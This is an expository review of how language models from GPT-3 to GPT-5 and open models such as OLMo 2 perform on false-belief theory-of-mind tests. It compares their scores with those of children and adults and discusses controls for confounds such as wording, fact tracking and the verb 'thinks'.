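These models wrote their answers freely, so they could score below 50% by refusing or by naming something other than the two containers. Davinci averaged 35% on belief questions here, compared with 55–60% in the earlier experiment. This experiment also used a later version of Davinci and gave it no worked examples, so the scoring method is only one possible reason for the difference.

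GPT-4's gap of 36 points is close to the 35-point gap between 95% and 60%. It tracked first-order beliefs to some extent, with a corrected score of 0.83 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.56. For second-order beliefs, the score is 0.36 + 0.64 − 1 = 0. If all its wrong answers named the other container, its answers to these second-order questions did not depend on what the characters knew. When SymbolicToM tracked the beliefs, the gap nearly closed.

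Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, got a good part of the same benefit from a prompt that told the model to work out what the character does and does not know, and then to think step by step. With ordinary prompting, GPT-4o (2024) got 80% of ToMi's false-belief questions right and 75% of all questions. It must have done worse on the other questions, so false beliefs were no longer its main weakness. With the new prompt, it scored about 91% on false-belief questions and 92% overall. Three small open models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B) rose from 55–62% on false-belief questions to 82–86%. Unlike SymbolicToM, the prompt leaves the model to track what the character knows, so these models could do more than their ordinary scores suggested.

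Reasoning models have a different weakness. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for ParaphrasedToMi, Sclar and colleagues' version of ToMi with more varied wording. For example, a character might tiptoe out of a room instead of exiting it. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models whose level of effort users can set. The corrected belief score in the last column assumes that each wrong answer named the other location.

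| Model | False belief | True belief | Average | Corrected belief score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% | 0.19 |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% | 0.36 |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 73% | 0.46 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% | 0.28 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% | 0.29 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% | 0.28 |

On a test with only false-belief stories, o1-preview would have looked perfect, and o3-mini would have seemed to improve greatly at higher reasoning effort. But o3-mini's true-belief score fell by as much as its false-belief score rose, because it named the first location more often without getting better at telling the two kinds of story apart. GPT-4o favored the second location, as GPT-3 had.

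GPT-4o's false-belief score here is less than half the score Jeon and Lee report for the original ToMi. The stories are worded differently, and the prompts may differ too, so neither score measures how well GPT-4o understands false beliefs in general.

### GPT-5 and the state of the evidence in 2026

GPT-5, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, does far better on a harder version of the Sally–Anne story. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot describes the test in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). The test comes from psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom's 2007 study of the "curse of knowledge", the tendency for what we know to distort our judgment of what others believe.

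One test uses a story about four containers in a row, colored blue, purple, red and green. Alice puts her violin in the blue one and goes out. Her sister Beth moves the violin, then rearranges the containers so that the red one is where the blue one was. The model has to give the percentage chance that Alice will look first in each container, with the four percentages adding up to 100. In one version Beth moves the violin to the red container, in another to the purple one, and in a third only to "another container". Alice's belief is the same in all three, so any difference between the answers must come from the information the model was given about where the violin went.

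Yongsatianchot collected 1,350 responses, varying the names, objects and colors. GPT-5 gave the blue container close to 100% in every version, even on its lowest effort setting. GPT-4o-mini gave it only 12–35% and spread the rest over the other containers, as if the question were where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave it 43% when the story left the new location open and about 77% when the story named it, which is the opposite of a curse of knowledge. In the versions that named the new location, GPT-4o tended to put 100% on either the blue container or the one now standing in the blue one's old place.

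People in the original study gave the blue container a 59–71% chance. Knowing where the violin was raised the chance they gave to the container holding it by 11 points, and by more when that container stood where the blue one had been. GPT-5 therefore reasons about Alice more consistently than people do, but this makes it a less accurate model of people. When Yongsatianchot asked it to predict the human answers, it overestimated the figure for the blue container at 80–85%.

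The models wrote these percentages in their replies, which may not match the probabilities they assign to the words "blue" and "red". The test also has no fact questions, so it can't measure the gap between belief questions and fact questions.

Nobody seems to have published paired fact and belief scores for a model released in 2026. The closest substitute is a study by de Haan and colleagues, who tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. They gave two points for a right answer with sound reasoning, and one for a near miss or an answer the model corrected when asked to explain. All the models got full marks on first-order Sally–Anne stories, and only Grok 3 mini lost points on second-order ones. But there were only three stories of each kind, and a model that passes 37% of such stories would still get all three right about one time in twenty.

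De Haan and colleagues also used the Imposing Memory test, which mixes true-or-false questions about what happened in a longer story with questions about what its characters think, including what they think about each other's thoughts. Averaged over the levels of difficulty, GPT-5 scored 100% on memory and 94% on mental states. Claude scored 100% on both when it wrote out its reasoning first, and 95% and 88% when it did not. DeepSeek R1 scored 95% and 88%, and Grok 3 mini 95% and 94%. These gaps are far smaller than GPT-3's on ToMi. The models also tended to miss the same mental-state questions, so the researchers could not rule out that those few questions were simply hard.

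## Comparing the scores with people and with what language statistics can supply

Comparing a score with chance shows only whether a model does better than guessing. To judge whether 60% or 75% on belief questions is a good score, we also need to know how people do on the same questions, and people rarely get all of them right. The comparison also matters to psychologists, who disagree about how much of our ability to reason about beliefs is innate and how much we learn, in particular from language. A base model learns only from language statistics, the patterns of which words follow which in text. If such a model answered belief questions as people do, text alone would be enough to produce that behavior. If it fell short, people might be using something besides language statistics, though the model might also be a poor learner.

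### Why text might not be enough

Sap and colleagues thought text was a poor source for learning about minds. Models like GPT-3 learn mostly from documents written for a general audience, such as news articles, books and Wikipedia pages. Writers usually leave out what they expect readers to know already, including obvious facts about how people think and react. The documents also show which words a writer chose, but not why, or what the writer could have said instead. If we ask where Taylor lives and someone answers "Somewhere in the U.S.", we infer that they don't know or don't want to tell us, because they could have been more specific.

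In conversation, we can see whether the other person has understood, but a document doesn't show its readers' reactions. Most passages also center on one protagonist, so they describe that person's thoughts more often than anyone else's. Consistent with this, Sap and colleagues found that GPT-3 did 5–15 points better on SocialIQA questions about the main person in a situation than on questions about the others.

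These explanations are speculative, and Sap and colleagues did not test them by changing a model's training data. Training text also includes many books and online forums, which *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) describes as rich in irony, jokes and misunderstandings.

### What language gives children

Studies of deaf children suggest that language helps people learn about beliefs. Deaf children of hearing parents, who often can't sign well, tend to develop theory of mind late. Deaf children of deaf parents do not, according to *Differential Effects of the Home Language and Literacy Environment on Child Language*. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes research in which deaf children with delayed language were late even on tasks that used as few words as possible, so the delay isn't just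 a matter of understanding the test. Children did better if they had larger vocabularies or understood sentences such as "Sally thinks that the cookie is in the drawer." Exposure to such sentences, and to words like "think" and "know", also predicts false-belief scores, according to *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*.

*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never acquired a spoken or signed language and communicated with their hearing families using gestures of their own. These adults did as well as two comparison groups at working out what another person could see and at recalling what a photograph showed after the scene had changed.

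In the false-belief test, each person first chose the best of three plates of cookies and found that the four cookies on the fullest plate were fake. They then predicted which plate a newcomer would choose. All four deaf adults predicted the plate with two real cookies, although the newcomer couldn't know about the fakes. The comparison groups were deaf signers of a new sign language and hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, and seven of these 14 people answered correctly. Half of the Spanish speakers passed, so lack of schooling alone doesn't explain the failures.

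The sample of four people is so small that all four would fail the cookie test about one time in nine even if the groups did not really differ. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* also describes contrary evidence from a study of deaf young adults, in which neither their sign language ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted their theory of mind scores. Some researchers also argue that infants have a basic form of theory of mind before they can talk, in which case it may help them learn language.

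Language may help children learn to reason about beliefs, but they learn language from people they can see and who respond to them. A base model learns from text alone, so testing one can show how much of that reasoning is possible without such interaction.

### The same passages for people and GPT-3

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave people and GPT-3 the same passages. They wrote 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, 192 passages in all. In one scenario, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket. The versions combine four choices:

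- Sean sees the move or misses it.
- The last sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".
- The passage mentions the box first or the basket first.
- The passage mentions the box last or the basket last.

Every passage mentions each location twice. Someone who always named the most recently mentioned location would score 50%, as would someone who always named the object's real location. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two habits with these passages, but not with ToMi. Which location came last had no significant effect on GPT-3's answers, although GPT-3 favored the box more when the passage mentioned it first.

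The researchers measured the log odds of the starting location against the final one, so a positive value is correct if Sean missed the move and a negative value is correct if he saw it. They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They avoided models trained on human ratings of their answers because those ratings add information beyond language statistics.

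This model chose the right location in 74.5% of the passages. When the researchers let it write the next word freely, it scored 73.4%, while the original Davinci, a base model, scored 60.4%. The extra training may account for part of the higher score, so that score is a less reliable measure of what a model can learn from text alone.

To get the human scores, the researchers recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one passage, completed the last sentence with a single word, and then answered a memory question and a reality question. The researchers excluded 513 people who got either question wrong, along with some others. Among the 613 who remained, 82.7% completed the sentence correctly.

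People score higher than GPT-3 only after these exclusions. Among everyone who named one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5%. The researchers prefer the human figure with the exclusions because three-quarters of the wrong answers to the fact questions named neither location, which suggests that those people weren't paying attention. This is reasonable, and psychologists use control questions with children in the same way. But GPT-3's score covers all 192 passages, including the 14% where it got at least one fact question wrong. A like-for-like comparison would exclude those passages too.

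GPT-3 got both fact questions right for 86% of the passages, so its accuracy on each kind of fact question was at least 86%. Its belief–fact gap was therefore at least 11 points. Davinci's gap on ToMi was about 35 points, but davinci is an earlier model and was tested on different stories.

### Whether GPT-3 accounts for people's answers

Two groups can have the same average score while getting different questions right, so Trott and colleagues also looked at individual passages. Suppose people complete these sentences using the same language statistics that GPT-3 has learned. GPT-3's log odds for a passage should then predict what people say about it, and knowing whether Sean saw the move should not improve the prediction. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation:

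log odds that a person says "box" = a + b × (GPT-3's log odds) + c × (whether Sean saw the move) + other features of the passage

c was not close to zero, as it would have been if GPT-3's probabilities captured everything that Sean's knowledge contributes to people's answers. Adding Sean's knowledge improved the prediction by a chi-squared of 30.4, where anything above about 3.8 is statistically significant. In a 2024 analysis of the same data, *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen put the effect of Sean's knowledge at 31.7 before accounting for GPT-3's probabilities, so those probabilities explained very little of it.

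This is a demanding test because GPT-3's log odds also vary for reasons unrelated to beliefs, such as how common the word "basket" is. This noise could keep c away from zero even if people relied entirely on language statistics. GPT-3's probabilities don't account for people's answers, but a better model of the same text might explain them better.

A model could also pass without showing how children learn. By age ten, a child has heard roughly 30–110 million words, while GPT-3's training text contained more than 200 billion. If a model needs that much text to learn something, its success is weak evidence about whether a child could learn it from the language children hear.

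### Forty-one open models

A result from one model may not hold for others. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 41 models that anyone can download, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, and compared them with the same 613 people.

| | Accuracy on the 192 passages |
|---|---|
| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% |
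| Best of the 41 (OLMo 2 13B) | 74.5% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 74.5% |
| People | 82.7% |

Fourteen of the models (34%) were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning that their log odds shifted significantly toward the final location when the character saw the move. Sensitivity is a weaker requirement than answering correctly, because a model that always gave the basket the higher probability, but by a smaller margin when Sean missed the move, would count as sensitive and still score 50%.

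The passages had been public for some time, so a model might have seen them in training. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, searched OLMo 2's training data and found that it did not contain them. OLMo 2 therefore didn't get its score by memorizing these passages, though it may have learned from similar stories.

Larger models scored higher, by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither instruction tuning nor the amount of training text had a significant separate effect. However, *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026), which followed OLMo 2 and Pythia through training, found that size helped only in models trained on a great deal of text.

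Model size isn't the only thing that affects scores. If the trend continued, a model ten times the size of OLMo 2 13B would match people, but seven larger models, most with at least 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but none beat OLMo 2 13B.

None of the 41 models accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers. The best single predictor, an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 13B, explained 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. Whether the character saw the move changed people's answers more than it changed any model's.

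### The effect of "thinks"

The models came much closer to people in how they responded to the verb in the last sentence. What Sean knows is the same whether the passage ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", but in the original experiment GPT-3 leaned toward the starting location after "thinks". In 2026, Trott and colleagues found that people do this too. The odds that a person named the starting location were nearly three times as high after "thinks" as after "goes to get". The size of this effect was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects.

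"Thinks" is a non-factive verb, so the clause after it need not be true. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compare "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" with "Alex knows that Bo went to the store." A speaker who was certain that Bo went would normally choose "knows", so "thinks" suggests that Alex may be wrong. If writers often use "thinks" this way, a model can learn from word patterns to associate it with mistaken beliefs.

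Working out what Sean believes is different because it depends on the events of one story. It may require a situation model, which represents who is where, who did what and what changed. Trott and colleagues suggest that this is harder to learn from language statistics, which would explain why the models match people's sensitivity to the verb but not to the character's knowledge.

The explanation is plausible, but the match in size is weaker evidence than it looks. The effect of "thinks" was stronger in larger models, so people's place in the middle of the range depends partly on how many small models were in the sample. The match also doesn't show that people learned the association from word patterns, since they could have learned it by noticing when speakers choose "thinks" over "knows".

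The association can also outweigh what happens in the story. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same passages to OLMo 2 32B, a larger base model. When the last sentence used "thinks", the model got 98% of the false-belief passages right but only 35% of the true-belief ones. With an action such as "goes to get" instead, it got 83% and 75% right. "Thinks" made the model worse at identifying whether the character had seen the move. Its corrected belief score, which measures how well a model distinguishes true from false beliefs, was 0.33 with the word and 0.58 without it.

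### How far the result extends

The 41 models are small by 2026 standards, and none is among the leading systems. They also had to choose a location without first writing out their reasoning.

The researchers checked whether completing a sentence put instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage. They asked 21 of these models questions about the same passages, such as "Where does David think the wine is?" Average accuracy was 62% with questions and 59.4% with sentence completion, and the best models did not improve. The format therefore explains little of the gap between these models and people.

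Trott and colleagues left out the leading closed models because their developers don't disclose enough about how they trained them. That makes sense for a study of what language statistics can supply, since outsiders couldn't tell how much of a high score came from text. But the best score of 74.5% doesn't establish a limit for language models in general. GPT-5, for instance, did almost perfectly on the story about Alice's violin, though it was also more consistent than people are.

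### Comparisons on other tests

All 192 passages are about an object that someone moves. Jones and colleagues built a broader set of six tests, called EPITOME, and gave it to text-davinci-002 and to people. The model dates from 2022, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. For the last test, the table gives the results of the second of two experiments.

| Test | What the reader has to work out | GPT-3 | People |
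|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | where a character thinks an object is | 74% | 83% |
| Recursive mindreading | which continuation fits a story with up to seven levels of thoughts about thoughts | 73% | 84% |
| Short story | what the characters in a Hemingway story think and feel | 62% | 46% |
| Strange stories | why a character says something that isn't literally true | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect requests | whether a remark such as "it's cold in here" is a request | 50% | 63% |
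| Scalar implicature | how many of three pizzas have cheese in the crust, given how many the speaker has checked | 45% | 73% |

GPT-3's scores on the short story, the strange stories and the indirect requests were not significantly different from people's. The last result is misleading. People were less likely to interpret a remark as a request for heat if the speaker knew that the heater was broken. GPT-3 classified every remark as a request, so it scored 50%, and the speaker's knowledge had no significant effect on its probabilities.

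GPT-3's high score on the short story seems to reflect good reading comprehension. The model answered every factual question about the story correctly, while people averaged 83%. The 55 people who also answered all of these correctly averaged 57% on the questions about mental states, close to GPT-3's 62%.

The recursive mindreading test allows a more direct comparison of beliefs and facts. Its control questions have the same number of levels as its mental-state questions but are about relationships such as "Megan's sister Lauren". GPT-3 did no better than chance on mental-state questions beyond the fifth level but showed no such drop on the control questions, so complicated sentences alone don't explain its difficulty. People stayed above chance on the mental-state questions at all seven levels.

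Van Duijn and colleagues compared 11 models with children in spring 2023. The 37 children aged seven and eight took Sally–Anne tests and a version of the strange stories. The 36 aged nine and ten took the Imposing Memory test. On average across all the tests, no base model reached the children's level, but several large instruction-tuned models approached or passed it, and GPT-4 did best.

The children's scores are a low standard for comparison, averaging 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order Sally–Anne test and 0.225 on the second-order one. The children had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, and two-thirds of the marks were for explaining those answers. Children of a similar age did much better in Wimmer and Perner's study, where they only had to point to a cupboard.

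The older children also had a belief–fact gap on the Imposing Memory test. They got more than 85% of the memory questions right at every level but one, while their scores on mental-state questions dropped after the first level and stayed low. A belief–fact gap on a hard enough test is therefore not evidence that someone lacks theory of mind.

Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning helped because it rewards a model for taking the user's perspective into account, much as people reward children for cooperating in conversation. But base models are also harder to test. In this study they were given differently worded questions, and the researchers thought the long prompts might also have held them back. In the 2026 experiment, where base and instruction-tuned models completed the same sentences, instruction tuning made no significant difference to accuracy. Its apparent benefit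 in the 2023 study may have come partly from making the models better at answering questions.

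## Checking whether wrong belief answers come from something other than belief reasoning

A model may do worse on belief questions than on fact questions for reasons other than difficulty with beliefs. Belief questions take more steps to answer, for example, and the right answer often conflicts with where the object really is. Psychologists argued about these differences long before anyone tested a language model, because they affect tests of three-year-olds too.

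### Bloom and German's case against the false-belief test

Bloom and German gave two reasons to stop treating the false-belief test as a test of theory of mind. One is that passing it also takes other abilities. Three-year-olds often pass when researchers simplify the question, make the object's move less noticeable, or remind them what the character had believed. But these changes lower the age of passing by only about six months to a year, so anyone who thinks children first understand false beliefs at around four can reply that they do so slightly earlier.

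Bloom and German thought it was a more serious problem that a child has to override a simple and useful rule to predict that Sally will look in the basket. The rule is that people go to where the thing they want is, which usually holds because beliefs are usually true. Overriding it takes effort even for a child who knows that beliefs can be false, and no redesign of the test can avoid this, because every false-belief test involves a false belief.

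Their other reason is that children who fail the test can still reason about minds. In a 1996 study by the psychologist O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, with a parent either present or absent. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture toward the shelf if the parent hadn't seen it put there. Bloom and German also point out that three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail the false-belief test, although three-year-olds are far better at communicating and pretending, so the two groups may fail for different reasons.

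Bloom and German still saw a use for the false-belief test. They thought that failing it may reveal little about a child or an animal, but that a chimpanzee passing it would be an important finding. If they are right, GPT-3's low scores on belief questions need at least as much scrutiny as later models' high scores.

### Extra steps without a mind: the false photograph

To say where Sally will look, a child has to remember two locations and answer with the outdated one. In 1990 the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik designed a task with the same structure that didn't involve beliefs. Someone photographs an object, which is then moved. The child, who can't see the photograph, has to say where the object is in the picture. If children could do this but failed the false-belief test, their problem would be with reasoning about beliefs.

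Young children found questions about photographs at least as hard as questions about beliefs. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with 66 children, using a doll that changed into a different-colored dress after someone had looked at it or photographed it.

| Correct answers | Zaitchik, age 3 | Zaitchik, age 4 | Perner and colleagues, age 3 | Perner and colleagues, age 4 |
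|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 41% | 84% | 34% | 76% |
| False photograph | 31% | 61% | 37% | 56% |

These averages suggest a general problem with outdated information. If that were the whole explanation, children who failed one task should also have failed the other, but the results on the two tasks were only slightly related. Of the 66 children, 38 passed both or failed both, compared with the 33 we would expect if the tasks were unrelated.

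Perner and colleagues also asked 17 younger children about a drawing that lay face down. Only 53% answered correctly, but 94% did when the experimenter pointed to the back of the drawing and made sure they looked at it. The children had apparently thought the question was about the scene in front of them instead of the picture. Directing attention to the person with the false belief did not produce a similar improvement, so the drawing and false-belief tasks seem to be hard for different reasons.

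Equal scores on the belief and photograph tasks are hard to interpret, but a gap between them is more informative. Bloom and German report that older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief test, which suggests that their difficulty really is with beliefs.

Photograph stories are just as easy to write for language models. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) uses one in which a photographer takes a picture of a food truck before its owner drives it to another street. The paper uses the stories to study how models work inside, not to compare scores. A model that did badly on both photograph and belief stories might simply have trouble with outdated information.

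### Whether the model has followed the story

A model may also get a belief question wrong because it lost track of events. Memory and reality questions don't fully rule this out, because working out who believes what also requires knowing who put the object in each place.

Rivière and colleagues checked this using the 192 passages that Trott and colleagues wrote for people and GPT-3. They added four sentences about the facts to each passage, one at a time, and compared the probabilities that models gave to the right and wrong endings. The table shows the sentences for a story in which John puts a shovel in a toolbox and another character moves it to a van. The last column is for OLMo 2 13B, the model that did best on beliefs.

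| Sentence to complete | Right answer | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| "At the start of the story, John put the shovel in the" | toolbox | better than on beliefs |
| "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" | van | better than on beliefs |
| "The person who moved the shovel to the van was" | the other character | better than on beliefs |
| "The person who put the shovel in the toolbox was" | John | tended to name the other character |

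They also wanted to know in what order these abilities appear, so they tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They used three OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four Pythia models, with between 14 million and 12 billion. The main stage of pretraining used 4–5 trillion tokens for the OLMo 2 models and about 300 billion for the Pythia models.

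The Pythia models stayed around chance on the belief passages at every size, and the smallest OLMo 2 model did little better. The two larger OLMo 2 models improved, but only late in the main stage of training. Averaged over its checkpoints, OLMo 2 13B got 49% of false-belief passages and 64% of true-belief passages right. Its accuracy on the fact questions generally rose earlier and higher, especially for the two questions about location. Rivière and colleagues plot the fact scores but don't report the numbers, so the exact size of the gap is hard to determine.

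We would expect this order if a model has to follow the facts before it can work out beliefs. Alternatively, the fact sentences may have been easier to complete because they closely matched the wording of the passages. Rivière and colleagues tried more uniform wording, such as "At the start of the story, the book was in", on the 13B model at the end of the main stage and found the same overall pattern.

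Poor grammar is an even less likely explanation for the late improvement. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 passed 80% on a test of grammar after seeing 0.05% of its training text, but needed 12.5% to beat chance on false beliefs. That is 250 times as much text. (The paper says about 25 times, so one of its figures is probably a misprint.)

OLMo 2 13B's belief errors don't come from losing track of the object. But the model had trouble identifying who put the object in its first location, and the original test asks about that character's belief.

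### The character who moved the object

Rivière and colleagues also changed whose belief the passage tested. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The original version ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the right answer depends on whether David saw the move. The new version tests Marta's belief instead. She moved the wine herself, so the answer is always the fridge.

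OLMo 2 13B gave the garage the higher probability when the sentence said that Marta "thinks". It also leaned toward the garage when David had missed the move, although what David saw has no bearing on what Marta knows. In the statistical analysis, "thinks" multiplied the odds of the garage by about nine, and David's false belief multiplied them by about two and a half. (These directions follow the paper's description of the results. The labels printed with the coefficients imply the reverse, apparently by mistake.)

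The same model usually answered correctly that Marta had moved the wine. Rivière and colleagues describe its representation of the story as incoherent, which seems fair. The model had the information it needed about Marta but didn't use it to work out what she believed.

If David's false belief affects the model's answer about Marta, the model isn't keeping their beliefs properly separate, which also makes its correct answers about David less convincing. It may have learned that "thinks" in a story about a hidden move usually goes with the old location, whoever is doing the thinking. That association would produce the right answer about David whenever he missed the move.

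We don't know how people would complete the sentence about Marta, because Rivière and colleagues tested only models. People might make some of the same errors, since Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" makes them more likely to choose the starting location too. But it would be surprising if many of them answered "garage" after just reading that Marta took the wine out.

### Who saw what

A model might follow the events but fail to identify who witnessed them. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested this step separately by building two new tests from existing ones. Percept-ToMi takes 600 belief questions from Sclar and colleagues' corrected version of ToMi and labels which characters perceived what each sentence describes. Percept-FANToM does the same for conversations that people leave and rejoin.

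Eight models had to list who had perceived each sentence in the ToMi stories and each remark in the conversations. On average, they got 78% of these lists right for ToMi and 93% for the conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro lowered the ToMi average, and the other six scored between 72% and 95%. All eight did about equally well on true-belief and false-belief conversations, and most did on ToMi too.

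A model could score 90% and still always be wrong about the one sentence in which the object moves. Jung and colleagues' next experiment makes this unlikely. They took five of the better models, used each model's own lists to remove everything the character hadn't perceived, and asked the belief question about what was left. Four of the five then got at least 91% of ToMi's false-belief questions right, so their lists must usually have been right about who saw the move. The fifth, Llama 3 70B, scored 74%.

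The researchers also tried giving the models correct lists alongside the full story, and using those lists to remove what the character had missed. The table combines the models' true-belief and false-belief scores into the corrected belief score, again assuming that every wrong answer names the other location.

| Model | Story alone | Writes out its reasoning first | Full story with correct lists | Only what the character perceived |
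|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The correct lists helped the models distinguish characters who saw the move from characters who didn't, though the models still did this far from perfectly. True-belief scores mostly improved, and seven of the eight models gained between 0.14 and 0.23 on the combined measure. Jung and colleagues concluded that the models hardly benefited from the lists and so had trouble inferring beliefs from perceptions. The lack of benefit holds for the false-belief scores, which rose for some models and fell for others.

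Four of the five models did better when they wrote out their reasoning, which gives some support to the idea that belief questions are hard because they take more steps. But this didn't close the gap between belief and fact questions for any of them.

The conversations were much harder. A model got credit only if it correctly answered five kinds of question about the same piece of information, and with the full conversation no model did this in more than 2% of false-belief cases. Given only the remarks the character had heard, GPT-4o reached 57% and GPT-4 Turbo 34%, but Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral stayed at 6% or below. Scores on true beliefs were also low, at 20% or less with the full conversation, which means that much of the difficulty can't be specific to false beliefs.

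All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. Jung and colleagues called for similar work on models at different stages of training. The two studies of OLMo 2 have since covered part of this, though neither included questions about who had perceived what. Jeon and Lee's 2026 prompt, which has a model work out what the character knows before answering, uses much the same idea as the lists.

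### The pull of the true answer

A model may work out the character's belief but still name the real location because the story makes it prominent. Bloom and German describe a task that tests for this in children without involving beliefs. An experimenter puts a marble in a box, then hides the box and a basket behind a screen. In front of the screen, the experimenter puts another marble in a copy of the box, then moves it to a copy of the basket. The child has to say where the marble behind the screen is. Three-year-olds fail this task too, so part of their difficulty with belief questions may be ignoring what is in front of them.

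In *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, Perner, Lang and Kloo argue that difficulty suppressing the real location can't be the full explanation. They gave 56 children aged three to six a card-sorting task, which requires children to stop following one rule and switch to another. Scores on it correlated at about 0.65 with scores on the usual false-belief test, and equally well with scores on a version in which children explain a character's mistake instead of predicting it. Explaining a mistake isn't supposed to require children to suppress the real location, so the second correlation should have been weaker if the tasks had only suppression in common.

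Jung and colleagues' best evidence from language models comes from removing the sentences about events the character had missed. Accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions then rose from 28–90% to 97–99% across the five models. They attribute the earlier errors to weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information. But with those sentences removed, the model also no longer has to work out which sentences to ignore, so the improvement doesn't show that suppression was the problem.

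A pull toward the real location also shouldn't cause errors on true-belief questions, because the real location is the right answer. But when given only the story, GPT-4o got 64% of true-belief questions and 90% of false-belief questions right, and Llama 3 70B got 45% and 80%. GPT-4o's answers about Alice's violin don't fit such a pull either. The pull can't explain errors away from the real location, but it may well explain errors by models that favor the final location, such as Claude 3 Sonnet, which got 89% of true-belief and 28% of false-belief questions right.

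### The wording of the question

The word "thinks" made OLMo 2 32B worse at telling true beliefs from false ones, but its effect differs between models. The table adds Kouwenhoven and colleagues' scores for three smaller OLMo 2 models at the end of pretraining, and corrected belief scores calculated from those scores.

| Model size | "Thinks": false belief | "Thinks": true belief | "Thinks": corrected | "Goes to get": false belief | "Goes to get": true belief | "Goes to get": corrected |
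|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29% | 75% | 0.04 | 25% | 77% | 0.02 |
| 7B | 56% | 69% | 0.25 | 4% | 100% | 0.04 |
| 13B | 94% | 19% | 0.13 | 54% | 90% | 0.44 |
| 32B | 98% | 35% | 0.33 | 83% | 75% | 0.58 |

The 13B model distinguished true from false beliefs better with "goes to get" than with "thinks", although its false-belief score was 40 points lower. Testing it only on false beliefs would wrongly suggest that it was excellent with "thinks" and close to guessing with "goes to get". In contrast, "thinks" made the 7B model somewhat more sensitive to what the character had seen. With "goes to get", the 7B model named the final location almost every time.

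To check whether the verb itself was responsible, Kouwenhoven and colleagues recorded the internal activity of an instruction-tuned version of the 7B model as it processed pairs of passages that differed only in whether they used "thinks" or "goes to get". For each scenario they tested, they averaged the differences from the other scenarios to get a "think vector". Adding this vector to "goes to get" passages raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true beliefs, much as the word "thinks" did. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the model's response to "thinks" is partly independent of the story.

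Further training changed these habits without removing them. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which are commonly used to turn a base model into an assistant, improved the smaller OLMo 2 models on false beliefs. They did not help with true beliefs, and they made the 32B model worse at them. Across the 17 models in the study, instruction tuning reduced the difficulty with false beliefs when "thinks" was absent, while training for reasoning increased it. A higher false-belief score after such training may therefore reflect a stronger preference for the first location.

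Wording may matter on ToMi as well. When Jung and colleagues kept only the sentences describing what the character had perceived and asked where the character would look, GPT-4o got 66% of true-belief questions right. With Sclar and colleagues' program, which asks "Where is the celery?" instead, GPT-4o got 100%. The two methods also prepare the story somewhat differently, but Jung and colleagues suspect that the simpler question explains the higher score.

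### What a gap shows after these controls

We could say that a model isn't making proper use of what the character saw if it still has a gap between belief and fact questions when we count only passages where it got every fact right (including who moved the object), balance the wording, and give true and false beliefs equal weight. That seems to have been the main problem for several models from 2023 and 2024. They could list who had perceived each sentence, and they could find the object once the sentences the character hadn't perceived were removed, but they didn't reliably combine these two steps.

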